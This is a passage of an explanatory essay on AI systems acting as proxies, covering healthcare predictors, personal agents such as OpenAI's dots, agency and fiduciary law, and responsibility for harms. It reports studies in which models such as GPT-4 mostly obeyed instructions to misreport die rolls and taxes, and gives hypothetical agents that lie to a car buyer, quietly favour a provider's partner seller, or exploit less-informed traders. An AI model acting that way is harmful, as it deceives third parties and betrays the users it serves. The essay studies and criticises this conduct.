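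GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 whether it was choosing for itself, another AI or a human. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a human. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who benefited, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for anyone else. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was an exception.

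Several of these models therefore had roughly the attitude that Thoma recommends for high-level proxies, even when choosing for one person. The result may not carry over to medical or driving decisions, because the tokens were hypothetical and no lives were at stake. In a separate test with sums of money, four of the leading models became more cautious as the expected payoff rose from $10 to $10 million.

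Makers could instead leave the attitude to risk open. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a training condition in which the model learns to be risk-neutral by default but lets a developer or operator specify a number α, which makes it value an amount x at −exp(−αx). With x in dollars and α at 0.02, the model values a coin flip for $100 or nothing the same as a guaranteed payment of about $28, so it would take a guaranteed $40 over the flip. The model adopts the user's own attitude to risk only if the developer or operator sets α to match it.

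Few philosophers seem to have answered Thoma's argument directly. Clatterbuck and colleagues come closest, and they treat user control as a matter of degree. At one extreme, an AI agent copies its user's attitude exactly, and at the other, the developer fixes one attitude for every situation. In between, the agent could follow its user's attitude within limits, or the user could choose from a menu of agents with different attitudes.

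Following the user's preferences within limits would suit an assistant that books restaurants, since a cautious user risks only a less interesting meal. It would work less well for cars. If the limits were wide enough to allow for every reasonable driver's preferences, a stranger's chance of survival would still depend on whose car was passing.

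## Software agents acting for people who could decide themselves

A healthcare proxy makes decisions because the patient cannot. People who use software agents can usually decide for themselves, and their agents could often reach them by phone within a minute. A nurse should ask a conscious patient whether he wants a blood transfusion, even if she would have guessed his answer correctly.

Incapacity therefore cannot justify what these agents do. Their users delegate for convenience, speed or scale. Someone may not want to spend an evening comparing internet providers, may react too slowly to bid in an online auction, or may have 200 messages to answer. These are good reasons to hand over a task, but they do little to justify letting an agent guess at the user's values. The auction case comes closest to incapacity because the agent cannot consult the user in the last second, but it could have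 done so beforehand.

A capable user also has more control than a patient does, because she can choose, correct and dismiss her agent. In England, a healthcare proxy cannot make a decision that the patient can make herself. Applying that rule to software would be absurd, because it would forbid a capable person to let an agent order her groceries. For capable users, the last-resort rule has to be replaced with one about when the agent must check with them.

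### What personal agents do

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, for Pro subscribers in September 2026. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Dots can work across a user's connected accounts, sign in to websites through a password manager, and help the user buy things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

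Much of this work raises no moral question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. Another dot rearranges shifts at a volunteer event, which may only require matching calendars, but could also mean deciding who gets a late shift that nobody wants. Writing to other people in the user's name raises more moral questions, because an email can make a promise, reveal a secret or mislead.

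### When an agent should check back

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation.
- **Allow all actions:** It carries out supported actions without further prompts.

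The last setting is not available as a default for a whole account, though users may be able to choose it for a single app. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for purchases, in which the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. According to its *Workspace agents security overview*, OpenAI's workplace agents also require human approval by default before they change anything, but the people who build them can alter that default.

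These rules sort actions mainly by type, which is a poor guide to their moral content. A rule about sending emails, for example, covers both an email confirming a viewing time and one hiding a fault from a buyer. Letting an agent send emails without asking does not mean the user has decided that it may deceive people. Millar's test for involving the user is based on the moral implications of a decision and the norms of its context, so it would distinguish between the two emails.

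Having agents ask about everything would not solve the problem, because people stop reading the prompts. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, discusses figures that Anthropic published for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. The approval rate alone might only mean that most of the commands were harmless, but human review caught just 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent.

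Suppose an agent would get its user's wishes wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and each interruption takes up attention she values at £1. If she catches every mistake the agent asks her about, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than £10, since 0.1 × £10 = £1. If she catches only 13.6 per cent of them, a mistake would have to cost more than about £74. The calculation leaves out harm to other people, which designers should add. It suggests that designers should use automated checks for technical dangers and save the user's attention for questions about her values.

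Personalisation could make users even less attentive. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, a theoretical paper, imagines an investor whose agent has learned from three years of her trades. The agent begins to exploit less-informed traders. She can see the transactions but does not intervene, because they feel like her own competent strategy. The paper predicts that people will be slower to notice harm when an agent fits them closely. This prediction still needs testing, but it is a reason for caution about the description of dots in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* as "an extension of you".

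### How well models know a user's moral views

An agent would have less need to ask its user if it could predict the answer. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, seeing 20 of a person's earlier choices about which patient should receive a kidney did little to help language models predict that person's other choices. The table gives the results for eight models and two simpler methods, which had to predict another 20 choices by each of 132 people.

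| Method | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Simple decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when given examples of the person's choices, but only to the level Gemini 1.5 Pro reached without any. Four of the eight models did worse with the examples. An agent built on one of them might mostly apply the same moral views to every user while supposedly representing each one.

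The models were also poor at recognising indecision. When people could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient, the best language model predicted 54 per cent of their answers. In a related test, four models never chose the coin. This matters because an agent should consult a user who is torn between two options.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task suited the simpler methods because each choice involved a few facts that a small program could learn to weigh. For now, the results still give little support for letting an agent answer moral questions from a record of its user's past decisions, and few users will leave their agents 20 neat examples of the same moral choice.

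Some participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined an AI healthcare proxy that would act only with a person's approval. Someone else would have to give that approval for an unconscious patient, but a user who is able to decide can give it herself.

### The law of agency

The law of agency already provides a model for capable people who delegate. One person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of, and under the control of, another (the principal). *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies this model to software that buys and sells online.

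The two models are related. An ordinary agent's authority traditionally ended when the principal lost capacity, which is why an American patient appoints a healthcare proxy through a *durable* power of attorney. But they differ on several points that matter for software:

| | Healthcare proxy | Agent in law |
|---|---|---|
| When she may act | When the patient cannot decide | While the principal wants her to |
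| Source of authority | The patient, a statute or a court | Agreement between principal and agent |
| Instructions | Those the patient gave while capable | The principal can give new ones at any time |
| Gaps in the instructions | Substituted judgment, then best interests | What the agent reasonably understands the task to require |
| Other parties to a deal | Rarely relevant | The agent should disclose whom she represents |

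Agents owe their principals obedience, care, loyalty and disclosure. Obedience means following instructions, but it leaves room for judgement. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells an agent to send a document by courier for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. She may reasonably pay $95 for the courier she trusts instead of $75 for the post. If she pays $150 without authority, she may have to cover the extra $50 herself. Care requires the agent to work competently and be informed.

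Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit. If you send an agent to buy goods for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she may not charge you $10,000 and keep the difference. Disclosure includes telling the principal what he or she needs to know. Agency law also has rules for the people on the other side of the deal. An agent who conceals that she represents somebody can be liable on the contract herself, because the seller had no one else to rely on.

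This fits a capable user better than the healthcare model, which offers little guidance on instructions given in real time or on strangers who negotiate with the proxy. But software does not agree to serve anyone and cannot pay the extra $50, so the duties have to fall on people or companies.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places fiduciary obligations on developers. A fiduciary has undertaken to act in another person's interests, and that person reasonably relies on them to do so. Lange argues that a company can undertake this through the design of its product, even if its terms of service deny it. A company would do so by offering an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests and invites her to confide in it for months. Altman seemed to invite this kind of reliance when he introduced dots as "an AI helper that always has your back".

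Lange derives four duties from the relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care would require developers to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Good faith would limit the purposes for which they may change an assistant people rely on. Candour would require them to give advance notice of important changes.

### Providers' conflicts of interest

In a hypothetical case adapted from Riedl and Desai, a user asks her agent to buy a record player for less than $500. The agent finds the same model for $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed her instructions, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer.

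A rule that proxies must follow known wishes would allow this purchase, because she asked for "less than $500". Applying substituted judgment would reveal the problem, since she would have chosen the cheaper one, but only if somebody knew both prices. The American safeguard against self-serving surrogates would probably not prevent the purchase, because it still mainly serves the user and no physician is there to review it.

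The loyalty rule in agency law is better suited to the problem, because it forbids secret profits even when the principal is happy with the result. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture that she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest has compromised her judgement.

The stricter rule matters more when one provider serves many people. A greedy relative can exploit one patient, and a doctor may notice. A provider that adds $25 to each of a million purchases takes $25 million from its customers, but hardly any of them would complain about $25. Users may also be less suspicious of software than of a salesperson. Sim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people facing possible losses see AI as having no selfish motives, but the company that instructs the software does have them, even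 if the software doesn't.

Lange would require a developer to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, otherwise to neutralise the conflict so that users are not affected, and to stop the conflicted activity if neither is possible. A shopping agent's provider could eliminate the conflict by refusing commissions from sellers. Lange's measures for neutralising conflicts include separating revenue staff from those who design the assistant's behaviour, holding independent reviews, and recording why the company made each decision.

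Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a similar standard for conversational agents, which currently have no fiduciary duty to their users. An agent that recommends small-business loans should disclose any money its provider receives from payday lenders. A serious conflict could be a reason for the agent not to answer. Disclosure is useful for a single loan but less so for hundreds of small purchases, where it would become another notice that people ignore. Eliminating the commission, or always showing the cheapest matching offer, would protect a busy user better.

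Some critics of these proposals object that a tool cannot owe anybody loyalty. Erickson replies that the duty can apply to the companies that design and deploy the tool, which seems sufficient. Critics also object that the duty would be impractical or hold back the industry, and Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices manage with similar duties. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a provider may have millions of clients, too many to know the way a lawyer knows hers.

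The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this problem of scale in 2019, when they criticised proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They also argued that the structure of a platform's business can put it in conflict with its users' interests, and that calling the platform a fiduciary might distract lawmakers from stronger measures. Lange responds by covering only assistants that people use over long periods, and by presenting the duties as an addition to regulation. The second response answers the worry about distraction only if lawmakers also see the duties as an addition. Lange also acknowledges that developers who look for hidden harms must observe their users more closely, which gives the developers more power.

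### When an agent should refuse

A duty to serve someone's interests can become paternalistic when she can decide for herself. Erickson considers a user who asks for advice about vaping. A strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is bad for her, but Erickson thinks the agent can give the information and warn her of the risks, though it should refuse to help with self-harm or serious wrongdoing. Millar similarly thinks a care robot should generally let Mia decide how much to drink at home.

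Makers also design agents to refuse some actions. OpenAI may deny a sensitive action outright instead of asking the user to approve it. AARP, an American organisation for older people, described an earlier OpenAI agent that asked before making purchases and was trained to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*).

When an agent refuses to make a transfer, the user can still open her banking app and make the payment herself, so the refusal overrides her less than it may seem to. Jane had no similar way around the physician who refused to turn off her ICD. The agent's refusal is more serious for a user who depends on it, perhaps because she cannot see a screen or use her hands. She would need another way to carry out her decision.

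The reason for a refusal matters too. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a more expensive record player because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty, which fits the values its developer trained into it. A human agent who spent her principal's money this way would be disloyal. But Riedl and Desai hold that a principal's instructions never override the law. Thoma's idea of a legitimate sphere of choice helps to separate these cases. The customer is entitled to choose among lawful shops, so the developer should not make that choice for her, but the agent may refuse to defraud a shop because she has no right to choose fraud.

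### Selling a car with a faulty gearbox

Suppose Martin asks his agent to sell his car for £6,000. The gearbox slips when hot, and a garage has quoted £1,500 to repair it. The agent can read the quote in Martin's email. Carol, a buyer, asks whether the gearbox has any problems. Martin has allowed the agent to answer messages without his approval.

If the agent must do what Martin would do, its answer depends on his character. Suppose he would write that the car drives perfectly. Substituted judgment would then require the agent to lie, and a more accurate model of Martin would only make it lie more reliably. In medicine, substituted judgment mostly governs what happens to the patient's own body, whereas the agent's lie would harm Carol.

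Serving Martin's interests gives Carol little more protection. The lie would gain him £1,500. If she found out and a dispute then cost him £4,000, he would still gain on average by lying as long as the chance of that was below 37.5 per cent (£1,500 / £4,000). Carol's safety should not depend on a theory of what is good for the seller, such as the view that honesty is good for Martin whatever it costs him.

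The third standard is the set of duties that bind anyone acting for someone else, whatever that person wants. For example, a human agent may not commit fraud for her client. In England, a private seller generally doesn't have to disclose every fault, but a buyer who relied on a false answer may be able to cancel the sale or claim damages. The table compares the three standards.

| Situation | What Martin would do | What serves his interests | What an agent's duties allow |
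|---|---|---|---|
| Carol asks about the gearbox | Deny the fault | Deny it if she is unlikely to find out | Tell the truth or decline to answer |
| Carol does not ask about faults | Say nothing | Usually say nothing | Say nothing, unless the law requires disclosure or the advertisement is misleading |
| Carol asks for his lowest price | Keep it secret | Keep it secret | Keep it secret without inventing a figure |

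Even with these duties, the agent still represents Martin, so it can bargain hard and keep his lowest price from Carol. It should also tell her that it is an AI agent acting for the seller.

Martin can choose among the honest options, so the agent should check with him before replying. It could tell him what Carol has asked, mention the garage's quote, and offer either to disclose the fault or to let him answer her himself. If he tells it to deny the fault, it should refuse and explain why. He could still lie to Carol himself, but the experiments on cheating through delegation suggest he may be less willing to.

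The agent should not reveal the quote to Carol against Martin's wishes, because he gave it access to his email for his own purposes. It also should not ignore her question and carry on with the sale. If Martin does not reply, it can tell her that it cannot answer questions about the gearbox and that she should have a mechanic inspect the car before she pays.

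## Who answers for a proxy's decision

Suppose Martin's agent had told Carol that the gearbox was fine. Carol cannot sue the software. Martin might say he only asked it to sell the car for £6,000, and the provider might say it never meant its product to lie. Healthcare law avoids some of this trouble by letting other people question a surrogate, overrule her, replace her and sometimes hold her liable.

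### Holding a proxy to account

In New York, a patient's appointed proxy, called a health care agent, must consult a doctor, nurse or other listed professional before making a decision, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2982*. The professional can ask for the agent's reasons and may find that she has misunderstood, for example, what a ventilator does.

To review a machine's decision, people would have to rely on its logs and explanations. A log can be more accurate than a relative's memory, but it is useful only if somebody reads it, and the Leiden hospital did not routinely read the data from ICDs after patients died. Explanations can mislead. Basu found that language models mention a patient's values even when those values barely affect their recommendations. An examiner can check for this by changing one fact about the patient and running the model again. This test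 wouldn't work on Ruth's daughter, because she cannot forget a conversation with her mother and decide again.

A New York court can override a health care agent's decision if the agent made it in bad faith or did not follow the legal standards, which start with the patient's wishes (FindLaw's *Special proceeding authorized*). Relatives who disagree with the agent may have to ask a court to do this. In a case before Justice Buscaglia, the court had made Albert Devlin's wife the guardian of his property, but his brother remained the health care agent Devlin had appointed. His wife asked the court to override one of the brother's decisions.

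A court could compare a machine's output with the patient's wishes in much the same way. Software has no intentions, so to find bad faith the court would have to examine the company, for example to see whether it had tuned a predictor to favour cheaper care. Doctors can often keep a patient alive while a court hears the case, but an implanted defibrillator (ICD) gives its shock within seconds, so somebody at the bedside needs a way to stop it.

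New York courts can also remove an agent who is unavailable, unwilling, incompetent or acting in bad faith. The equivalent for a machine is withdrawal from service. Removing Ruth's daughter affects only Ruth, but a serious fault in one copy of a predictor is evidence against every copy, so a hospital that finds such a fault should stop using the predictor for all its patients. Makers cannot withdraw an implant so easily, because patients depend on it and removing it takes surgery.

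According to FindLaw's *Immunity*, a New York agent has no civil or criminal liability for a healthcare decision she makes in good faith, and doctors who honour it in good faith have the same protection. This protection seems right for a relative doing a painful job, usually without pay. It would be much harder to justify for a company that sells predictions, which can test its product and buy insurance.

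Still, a wrong prediction alone should not make the company liable, because a P4 that is right 90 per cent of the time will be wrong about one patient in ten even when it works as advertised. Better grounds for liability would be that the company overstated the P4's accuracy, failed to test it on patients like this one, or ignored reports of errors.

### Whether a machine can be appointed

A machine cannot legally serve as a healthcare proxy in New York or in England and Wales. Both laws limit who may serve in terms that exclude AI, though neither mentions it.

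Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2020), a health care agent is "an adult to whom authority to make health care decisions is delegated". An adult here is a person who is at least 18, has a child or has married. Software is not legally a person, so it does not qualify as a health care agent.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for health decisions must be "an individual who has reached 18", so a company cannot hold the role. A trust corporation, a company that manages assets for other people, may be an attorney only for property and financial affairs. A document that breaks these rules gives the attorney no authority. Deputies appointed by the court must also be at least 18 and must consent to the role, as Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19* sets out.

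Ruth therefore cannot appoint a P4, but she could appoint her daughter and ask her to follow one. In New York, the daughter would have good reason to comply, because an agent must follow the patient's wishes. In England, she would have to consider the request but still decide in Ruth's best interests, so she could not simply adopt the P4's output.

These rules do not apply to Jane's ICD, because nobody appoints it. Legally, it is a treatment she agreed to, even though it passes Millar's test for a moral proxy. A hospital could also use a predictor without giving it any legal authority. If staff always followed its output, it would be making the decisions in practice, but the rules for removing an agent would not apply to it.

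### Users, designers and the responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm, we could hold the user responsible because she chose to delegate to it. We could hold the designer responsible for determining what the machine could do, as Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf do for programs that cannot modify themselves. We could also divide responsibility between the user and the designer.

Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is responsible for a machine's decision. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007. We normally blame people only for things they had some control over and could have foreseen. The user of a learning system does not control its individual decisions, and its engineers may be unable to predict them.

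*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) places responsibility with people and institutions. It describes AI failures as failures of governance, and finds the same pattern of delegated authority in the myths of the Golem and of Talos, the bronze guardian of Crete. But this leaves open which people are responsible when all of them were careful.

Millar's question about whom a device ought to have acted for can help identify who is responsible. If Jane's ICD shocks her while she is dying of cancer, the immediate cause is a device that worked perfectly, but asking his question identifies the physician who refused to turn it off. This approach works well when somebody has kept the device from acting for the right person, but is less helpful when the device did act for the right person and the harm was an accident.

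### Jacinta's car

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses accidents of this kind. In her main example, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car. To avoid traffic, the car turns down a tree-lined street where sunlight and shadow fall in stripes across the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars. Because of the light, the sensors detect the child a few seconds late. The car prompts Jacinta to take over, but she does not have enough time, and the car hits and injures the child.

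Nobody foresaw this, and nobody could have prevented it in the last few seconds. Porter argues that people are still responsible, and starts from the case of drunk driving. By the time a drunk driver hits someone, he may have little control over the car or awareness of what he is doing, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink and drive.

Porter's *principal-proxy tracing principle* extends this to delegation. Anyone who takes part in the decision to delegate to an autonomous system is as open to moral appraisal for the results as if she had acted in person. Starting something does not make a person responsible for everything that follows. If you organise a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, you are not responsible for his injury. Delegation is different because you authorise the proxy to take your place in the task and agree to lose control over the details.

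Someone who is open to appraisal has to justify their part in the decision but is not necessarily to blame. Porter thinks people avoid blame only if they were not negligent, considered moral questions such as whether the people at risk also benefit, and had a purpose that justified the risk. The table shows how this applies to Jacinta's case.

| Who | Part in the delegation | Possible grounds for blame |
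|---|---|---|
| Jacinta | Hands the driving over to the car | She made the trip only to enjoy a new toy |
| Regulators | Approve the car for public roads | They accepted too much risk, or wanted to show off national technology |
| Engineers | Design and test the car's behaviour | They did not test the sensors in dappled light, or cared mainly about sales |

The condition about purpose seems too strict in Jacinta's case. Suppose the car drives much more safely than she does. A neighbour takes the same trip in the same model because it is safer, while Jacinta just enjoys being driven. They impose the same risk on the child, and Jacinta would have imposed a greater one by driving herself. We may admire the neighbour's reasons more, but it is hard to see why only Jacinta should be to blame for an injury.

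If everyone meets Porter's conditions, nobody is to blame for the accident. She accepts this, but denies that it leaves a gap in responsibility, because the people involved must still explain what they did. This distinction is useful because the child's family can reasonably demand an explanation, and probably compensation, even if nobody deserves blame.

In healthcare, responsibility usually falls on the proxy, so Ruth's daughter answers for what she does to Ruth, the principal. The principle reverses this, because in Porter's account the principals answer for what their proxy does to other people. If a hospital used a P4 to make a decision about Ruth, then under the principle the staff who relied on it, the officials who approved it and the engineers who built it would answer for that decision. Ruth would answer for it only if she had asked for the P4 while she had capacity.

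Human proxies can share responsibility with their principals. Porter describes a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing that the tenant will become homeless. The philosopher Frances Kamm places full responsibility for the consequences on the landlord. Jeff McMahan replies that the lawyer's duty to her client may not outweigh the reason against the eviction, and that she can resign. Porter agrees that proxies share responsibility if they knowingly carry out a wrongful task or deliberately go beyond their instructions. She thinks machines could one day share responsibility too, but that current ones are not moral agents. Replacing a human proxy with a machine therefore removes a person who might have refused to carry out a wrongful task.

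### When sharing responsibility is unfair

Thoma argues that dividing responsibility between users and designers is unfair when a choice can be justified from only one side's point of view, which can happen when the two differ about risk. If a fleet of cars is cautious, as its users would want, more people will almost certainly die in total, and it would be unfair to hold the designers responsible for those deaths. If the cars gamble, they will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and it would be unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that made sense only across the whole fleet.

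One reply is that the user decided to deploy the machine, perhaps knowing how it would behave. Thoma accepts that this is usually true, but thinks it is still natural for the user to resist responsibility for a feature that only makes sense as a public safety policy. This objection is strongest against blaming both parties for the same choice. We can avoid much of it by asking each party to answer for a different choice. The maker would answer for how the car trades off risks, and the passenger for using it in a snowstorm after a warning.

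The law sometimes places all the liability on users. In Thoma's example, German law makes users liable for damage caused by parking sensors. This rule is easy to defend when the driver is still steering and can look behind her. It would be much harder to defend in Jacinta's case, since she had only a few seconds to take over.

Luck is another reason not to single out users. Thousands of people may use the same car in the same way, but only a few will encounter a child in dappled light. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin therefore suggest holding all users of such machines responsible as a group. Thoma points out that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid this unfairness. That seems simpler for compensation, because the company can spread the cost across everyone who buys the car.

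### Cheating through a machine

All these accounts assume that people delegate in good faith, but delegation can also help them do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it for them. In the first study, all 597 participants used the method the researchers assigned. In the second, with 801 participants, those assigned to a program could choose to report for themselves instead, and about half did. The table shows how many people were honest. For the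 second study's program conditions, it counts only those who delegated.

| Method | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the rolls yourself | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
| Write a rule for each roll | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Choose example data to train the program | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

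People cheated most when they did not have to spell out the lie. Someone writing rules has to tell the program to report a rolled one as a six, but someone using the dial only has to set it to favor profit.

The figure for the dial probably overstates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have had about a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. But random choices cannot explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit. That is roughly 30 to 40 per cent of everyone who used it, compared with the 14 per cent expected by chance.

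The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions were dishonest, and people did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. But the human agents behaved very differently from the machines. The 975 people in this role could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, yet many gave it up rather than cheat.

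In a second, more realistic task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. This study used instructions from 695 people and had 869 human agents. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The next table shows how often agents obeyed when someone asked them to cheat as much as possible.

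| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also usually obeyed. Köbis and colleagues added warnings, from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to put it there. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, since the die rolls paid at most 60 cents.

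Delegating a decision can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game in which a group must contribute enough money to prevent a loss for everyone. Human proxies can also help people avoid blame for selfish decisions. The same paper describes an experiment by John Hamman and colleagues, in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose agents who would give the least away.

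Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. That evidence is more useful when the instructions are specific. A rule to report every rolled one as a six almost amounts to admitting dishonesty, while a dial set to profit leaves room for excuses. If Martin had to tell his agent explicitly to deny the fault, he would find it harder to claim later that he never wanted it to lie. Designers should therefore make users state morally important instructions explicitly, and should keep a record of them.

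### When an agent feels like part of oneself

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat through machines partly because delegation lets them keep some distance from the lie. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, the theoretical paper about the investor and her trading agent, describes the opposite danger, that a user may feel so fully in charge of a personalised agent's actions that she examines them less. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues do not test this theory because they did not vary how personalised the agent was.

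The two explanations make different predictions about authorship and intervention. If distance is the problem, users should feel less authorship of the agent's actions. If the moral shield is real, they should feel just as much authorship but take longer to step in when the agent's behaviour gradually becomes harmful. Researchers could give some people a personalised agent and others a generic one, let both agents drift towards harm in the same way, and measure how long each group takes to intervene. The drift would have to be subtle because, according to the paper, the shield should fail when harm is obvious or severe.

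The remedies differ too. Someone who keeps her distance might behave better if she had to look at what her agent had done. The investor can already see her agent's trades, so more transparency might not help her, but a review by someone else could. Surrogates already face such review, since a doctor can challenge a daughter who seems to be confusing her own wishes with her mother's.

### The burden of deciding

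Earp and colleagues hope that a P4 would relieve some of the distress of deciding for a dying relative. The experiments on cheating may make that relief look suspicious, because people in them used machines to avoid a feeling that might have kept them honest.

But guilt plays a different role in the two cases. Someone who lies about a die roll has done something wrong, and her discomfort is a reason to stop. Ruth's daughter may feel guilty about refusing the ventilator even if she has followed her mother's wishes exactly. There is nothing obviously wrong with sparing her that guilt. The widow in Sim and colleagues' workshops chose CPR she expected to fail so that her children would not blame themselves.

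The relief is a moral problem if it comes from no longer thinking about the decision. Suppose the P4 predicts that Ruth would refuse, and her daughter agrees at once because she cannot bear to discuss it. The daughter may never mention that Ruth changed her mind last week. Using the model would spare the daughter some pain, but Ruth would lose the person most likely to notice a mistake.

New York law already relieves healthcare agents of one burden, legal liability, provided they decide in good faith. A hospital could similarly ask a daughter who uses a P4 to tell the doctors what she knows about her mother and what she thinks her mother would want before seeing the prediction. If the prediction matched her view, she could take comfort in that. If even giving her view was too painful, she could ask another relative to decide, or leave the decision to the doctors, who would then have to answer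 for it.

Taking the decision away from her altogether might not relieve her. If the hospital followed the P4 over her objections, she could still feel responsible for her mother's death despite having had no control over it. Thoma describes the same burden for users of machines whose settings they cannot choose.
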